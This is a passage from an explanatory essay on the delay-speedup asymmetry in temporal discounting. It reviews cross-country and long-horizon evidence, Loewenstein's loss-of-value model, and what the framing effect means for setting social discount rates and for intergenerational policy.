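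Hurt feelings could still be part of the explanation, although the argument rules them out as the whole of it. Listing the merits of the other option first may make a person less attached to what they were expecting, and so reduce the hurt. Feelings could also explain why choices did not reverse when the listed thoughts did.

A neutral frame would help to separate the two accounts, because only loss aversion predicts a larger shift for lost time than for gained time. In its basic form, query theory gives the expected option the advantage of being considered first in both frames. To explain a larger advantage in the delay frame, it would need a further assumption, such as the imaging study's suggestion that sooner rewards come to mind in more detail. Scholten and Read's comparisons with a neutral frame somewhat favour loss aversion. But Scholten and Read did not record participants' thoughts,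 and Weber, Appelt and their colleagues recorded thoughts without including a neutral frame.

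## How far the result reaches: countries, longer delays and the distant future

The experiments behind these explanations each involved at most a few hundred people and waits of up to four years. Evidence from other countries and on much longer waits is more limited and harder to interpret.

### Sixty-one countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical sums of money. They looked for five departures from discounted utility theory and reported that 29% of participants showed the delay-speedup asymmetry. The rate ranged from 9% in Uruguay to 50% in Slovakia. Of the other four departures, only steeper discounting of gains than of losses was more common (39%).

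Participants began with neutral choices between a sum now and a larger sum in a year. In the United States, the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. For people who took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then, if they still wanted the money now, to $750. For people who preferred to wait, it fell to $510 and then to $505.

The researchers used these answers to pick one later sum for the remaining questions. For someone who had turned down $550 but chosen to wait for $600, the speedup question was whether to wait a year for $600 or give up $100 of it to be paid now. The delay question was whether to take $500 now or wait a year for an extra $100.

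Ruggeri and colleagues planned to use both questions but found them redundant and not very sensitive, so they dropped the delay question and compared the speedup answers with the neutral choices. The 29% figure therefore does not cover the delay frame, where Scholten and Read found the stronger evidence of a shift.

It is also unclear which way the participants counted in the 29% switched. The study defines the asymmetry in Loewenstein's direction, meaning that a person takes the smaller sum now when the extra money is presented as a bonus for waiting, but waits for the larger sum when being paid early means accepting a reduction. When the neutral choices stand in for the delay question, most people cannot show this pattern. Someone who saw $600 in the speedup question had already chosen to wait for it, so waiting again is consistent and taking the $500 is a switch in the opposite direction.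 Only people who had refused every later sum, including $750, could switch in Loewenstein's direction.

The published scores allow a rough check. Each person scored from 0 to 5 on the first set of choices, where 5 means always taking the money now. In Denmark the average was 2.6 (standard deviation 1.5), so at most about 30% of participants can have scored 5, yet 43% of participants count as showing the asymmetry. In Lebanon the average was 4.8 (standard deviation 0.9), so at most about 14% ever chose to wait, but 18% count as showing it.

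If the procedure worked as described, some of the people counted in Denmark switched away from Loewenstein's prediction and some of those counted in Lebanon switched towards it. The rates were also very low in Argentina, Iran and Turkey (10% or 11%), where participants nearly always took the money now. If the asymmetry could appear only in people who took the money now, these countries should have had some of the highest rates.

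Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the 29%. The speedup question uses a sum close to the person's point of indifference, where people may change their answer for no particular reason. If half the participants had answered the speedup question at random, a quarter of the whole sample would have contradicted their earlier choice even if the framing had no effect. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by asking the same neutral question twice and counting the changed answers, but Ruggeri and colleagues did not do this.

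The choices also involved hypothetical money. A reviewer in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2022) warned that the differences between countries might reflect how people report their preferences rather than the preferences themselves. Most participants in Japan were paid, and they showed the asymmetry about as often as unpaid participants, but their payment did not depend on their choices.

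The sample is a strong basis for the study's main conclusion, that people in many countries discount the future and make inconsistent choices about it. It is a much weaker basis for conclusions about Loewenstein's asymmetry. Scholten and Read's study of 190 people in Portugal is more informative about the asymmetry because it compared all three frames and the direction of its result is clear.

### Waits of up to thirty years

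In Scholten and Read's data, the asymmetry shrank as the wait grew. Malkoc offers an explanation based on how vividly people picture the outcome.

In delay questions, the yearly rate usually falls as the wait gets longer. People in Thaler's 1981 study wanted an extra $50 to wait three months for a $250 lottery prize and an extra $100 to wait a year, which implies yearly rates of 107% and 40%. Malkoc found that the rate falls less steeply in the speedup frame. One explanation is that people picture a reward they are about to receive in concrete detail and a distant one more abstractly, and the concrete picture makes even a short postponement hard to accept. Because the delay rate starts higher and falls faster, it moves closer to the speedup rate as the wait gets longer, which fits the shrinking gap.

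To test the idea, Malkoc compared participants who had visualised the outcome with others who had not, and concluded that differences in concreteness can explain the two patterns. Kim and Zauberman (2009) cite the published version of this work among several studies in which people who thought more abstractly showed less of the extra impatience about short waits.

Ebert and Prelec, in *The Fragility of Time*, argue more broadly that people's choices respond too weakly to the length of a wait, and that small changes to the task can easily strengthen or weaken the response. In a recent example, *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) compared waits given as a calendar date with waits given as a length of time. In their two studies, a wait given as a date felt as long as a stated delay of only about 83% or 93% of its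 length. This effect differs from Loewenstein's, but it also changes how long a wait seems without changing the wait itself.

Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick and Read that used a much longer delay of thirty years. When people named the amount in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000. When they named the amount today that would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50. A dollar in thirty years is worth one cent today according to the first answer, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year, and fifty cents according to the second, which implies a rate of about 2%.

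Nobody told these participants to expect the money at either date, so the experiment did not use delay and speedup frames. But the two questions fixed different amounts, which Sawicki and Białek believe has the same effect.

The exact figures are not very reliable. According to Frederick and colleagues, people often answer such questions with a simple rule or a round multiple, and both $10,000 and $50 look like answers of that kind. The size of the gap is still remarkable, because both questions concern the same thirty years.

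### Fifty years of compounding

Small differences between yearly discount rates lead to very large differences in present value over long periods. Shelley's average rates for receipts were 20% in the delay frame and 15% in the speedup frame. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $110 today at 20% and about $920 at 15%.

This calculation only illustrates compounding. Shelley asked about waits of six months to four years, and the same two rates may not hold over fifty years.

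Loewenstein's own explanation, the loss-of-value model, predicts something different. In this model, a person who must wait asks for a premium of λ times the value lost by waiting. The premium has a ceiling because waiting can't destroy more than the reward's whole value. If λ is 2 and the neutral rate is 15%, a person in the delay frame would ask for about 2,170 times the original sum to wait 50 years, or about twice the neutral amount. The implied delay rate is 16.6% a year, not 20%.

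The prediction for the speedup frame depends on whether the payment counts as a loss. If it does not, the person applies the neutral rate and divides the future sum by 1,080. If it does, each dollar they pay weighs as much as two dollars gained, so they will give up at most about half of the reward to have it now, which means they treat a dollar in 50 years as worth about 50 cents.

| Assumption | Speedup frame divides a sum due in 50 years by | Delay frame divides it by |
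|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly rates of 15% and 20% | 1,080 | 9,100 |
| Loss of value, payment at face value | 1,080 | 2,170 |
| Loss of value, payment counts as a loss | 2 | 2,170 |

The last row resembles the answers about thirty years, where people in effect divided the future sum by 2 in one question and by 100 in the other. The model reproduces both answers with λ at 2 and a neutral rate of 14%. This may well be a coincidence, since half is an obvious round number to give. Even so, an asymmetry in yearly rates that shrinks over the first few years could still have a very large effect on the value of a distant sum.

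### Two ways to set a social discount rate

Governments also use a yearly discount rate, called a social discount rate, to compare the present cost of a project with benefits that will arrive decades later. One way to choose the rate is to observe how people trade present money against future money, on the grounds that a government spending the public's money should respect the public's preferences. The other is to derive it from an ethical view about how much the well-being of people at different times should count.

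A choice the United States military gave more than 60,000 of its members when it was shrinking shows how the first method might work. They could take either a lump sum or yearly payments. One member with nine years of service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The two options were generally equal in value at a discount rate of 17.5%, and the market interest rate was 7%. According to Frederick and colleagues, over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, which implies discount rates above 17.5%.

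If a government used a discount rate of 17.5% a year to evaluate a flood barrier, preventing $1 million of damage in 50 years would be worth about $315 today. Few people would accept that this figure reflects the public's considered view of floods in 50 years, even though the rate came from choices involving real money and large stakes.

Discount rates inferred from other observed choices vary widely. Frederick and colleagues collected dozens of estimates published since 1978, which ranged from −6% a year to infinity and did not converge over time. Three analyses of the same data on wages and dangerous jobs estimated the rate at 11%, 2%, and between 1% and 14%. Many of the estimates also reflect expected inflation, doubts about whether the money will arrive, or the hope of being richer later. Frederick and colleagues suspect that without these influences, many choices would show little or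 no preference for having well-being sooner.

The ethical method starts from the formula for discounted utility, in which an extra dollar in the future can count for less either because of the rate of time preference, ρ, or because people will be richer by then. Economists usually combine the two reasons in the Ramsey rule, which is approximately:

r = ρ + ηg

g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, so ρ is zero. If g is 2% and η is 1.5, r is 3%, and the $1 million of flood damage in 50 years is worth about $228,000 today.

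This is why the philosopher John Broome, whom Frederick and colleagues quote, thinks that economists and philosophers disagree about discounting less than they appear to. Economists usually discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers usually have well-being in mind, and a person can consistently discount goods without discounting well-being.

### Why the frame matters for policy

Better data cannot fix the problem that the delay-speedup asymmetry creates for the first method. Researchers can use real money to reduce careless answers and can adjust the results for inflation. But if people apply one rate when they expect the benefit now and another when they expect it later, the government will still have two rates, even if both are measured perfectly.

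Using the neutral frame does not solve the problem, because there is more than one neutral question. Loewenstein asked two groups of students how much they would pay for a $100 restaurant certificate. One group could use it immediately and the other only after six months, and the amounts they offered did not differ significantly. But students would pay $10 to bring the date forward by six months and wanted $23 to put it back by the same amount. Depending on the question, the same half year was worth almost nothing, $10 or $23, and the lowest figure came from the question that did not involve changing the date. The thirty-year answers show a similar problem, since two neutral questions implied very different rates.

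The problem is less serious for governments that infer a discount rate from financial markets, because the return on a government bond does not depend on the wording of a questionnaire. But few bonds run for much more than thirty years, and people who have not been born cannot trade them.

The Ramsey rule also has no term for what a person expected. People can disagree about ρ and η, but they can argue about these values openly. The frame becomes a problem again only if economists estimate ρ and η by asking people to choose between present and future rewards.

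### Present and future people

Long-term policy often moves a benefit from one group of people to another. For example, a region's present residents may be able to pump its groundwater or leave it for people who will live there in 50 years. If the present residents think of the water as theirs, leaving it in the ground is a sacrifice, and they may want a very large future benefit to justify it. If they think it belongs to the later residents, pumping it means taking something away, and they may want a large present benefit to justify that. The first view implies a higher discount rate than the second.

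This is an inference from the asymmetry, not a finding. The experiments described so far shifted the dates of rewards and bills within one person's life, usually by a few months or years. In the groundwater case, the person making the judgement does not wait for anything, and someone else bears the loss. That might weaken loss aversion, although the order in which people think of reasons could still favour whichever plan they regard as normal.

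Costs would probably show the reverse pattern, as bills do. Residents who expect to pay now to clean up a polluted site may see little reason to leave a larger bill to their successors. If the existing plan already leaves the bill to their successors, residents may want a large saving before they agree to pay early. The asymmetry would favour the existing plan for both benefits and costs, so whoever writes that plan would have considerable influence over the outcome.

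Such a pattern also might not be a mistake. Loewenstein and Prelec could call the asymmetry a framing effect because the delay and speedup questions describe the same options, but ownership can make the options different. If the groundwater belongs to later residents, pumping it wrongs them in a way that using one's own water does not, and a person who demands more to justify pumping it is responding to that moral difference. Measurements of people's impatience cannot settle who has a claim to the water.
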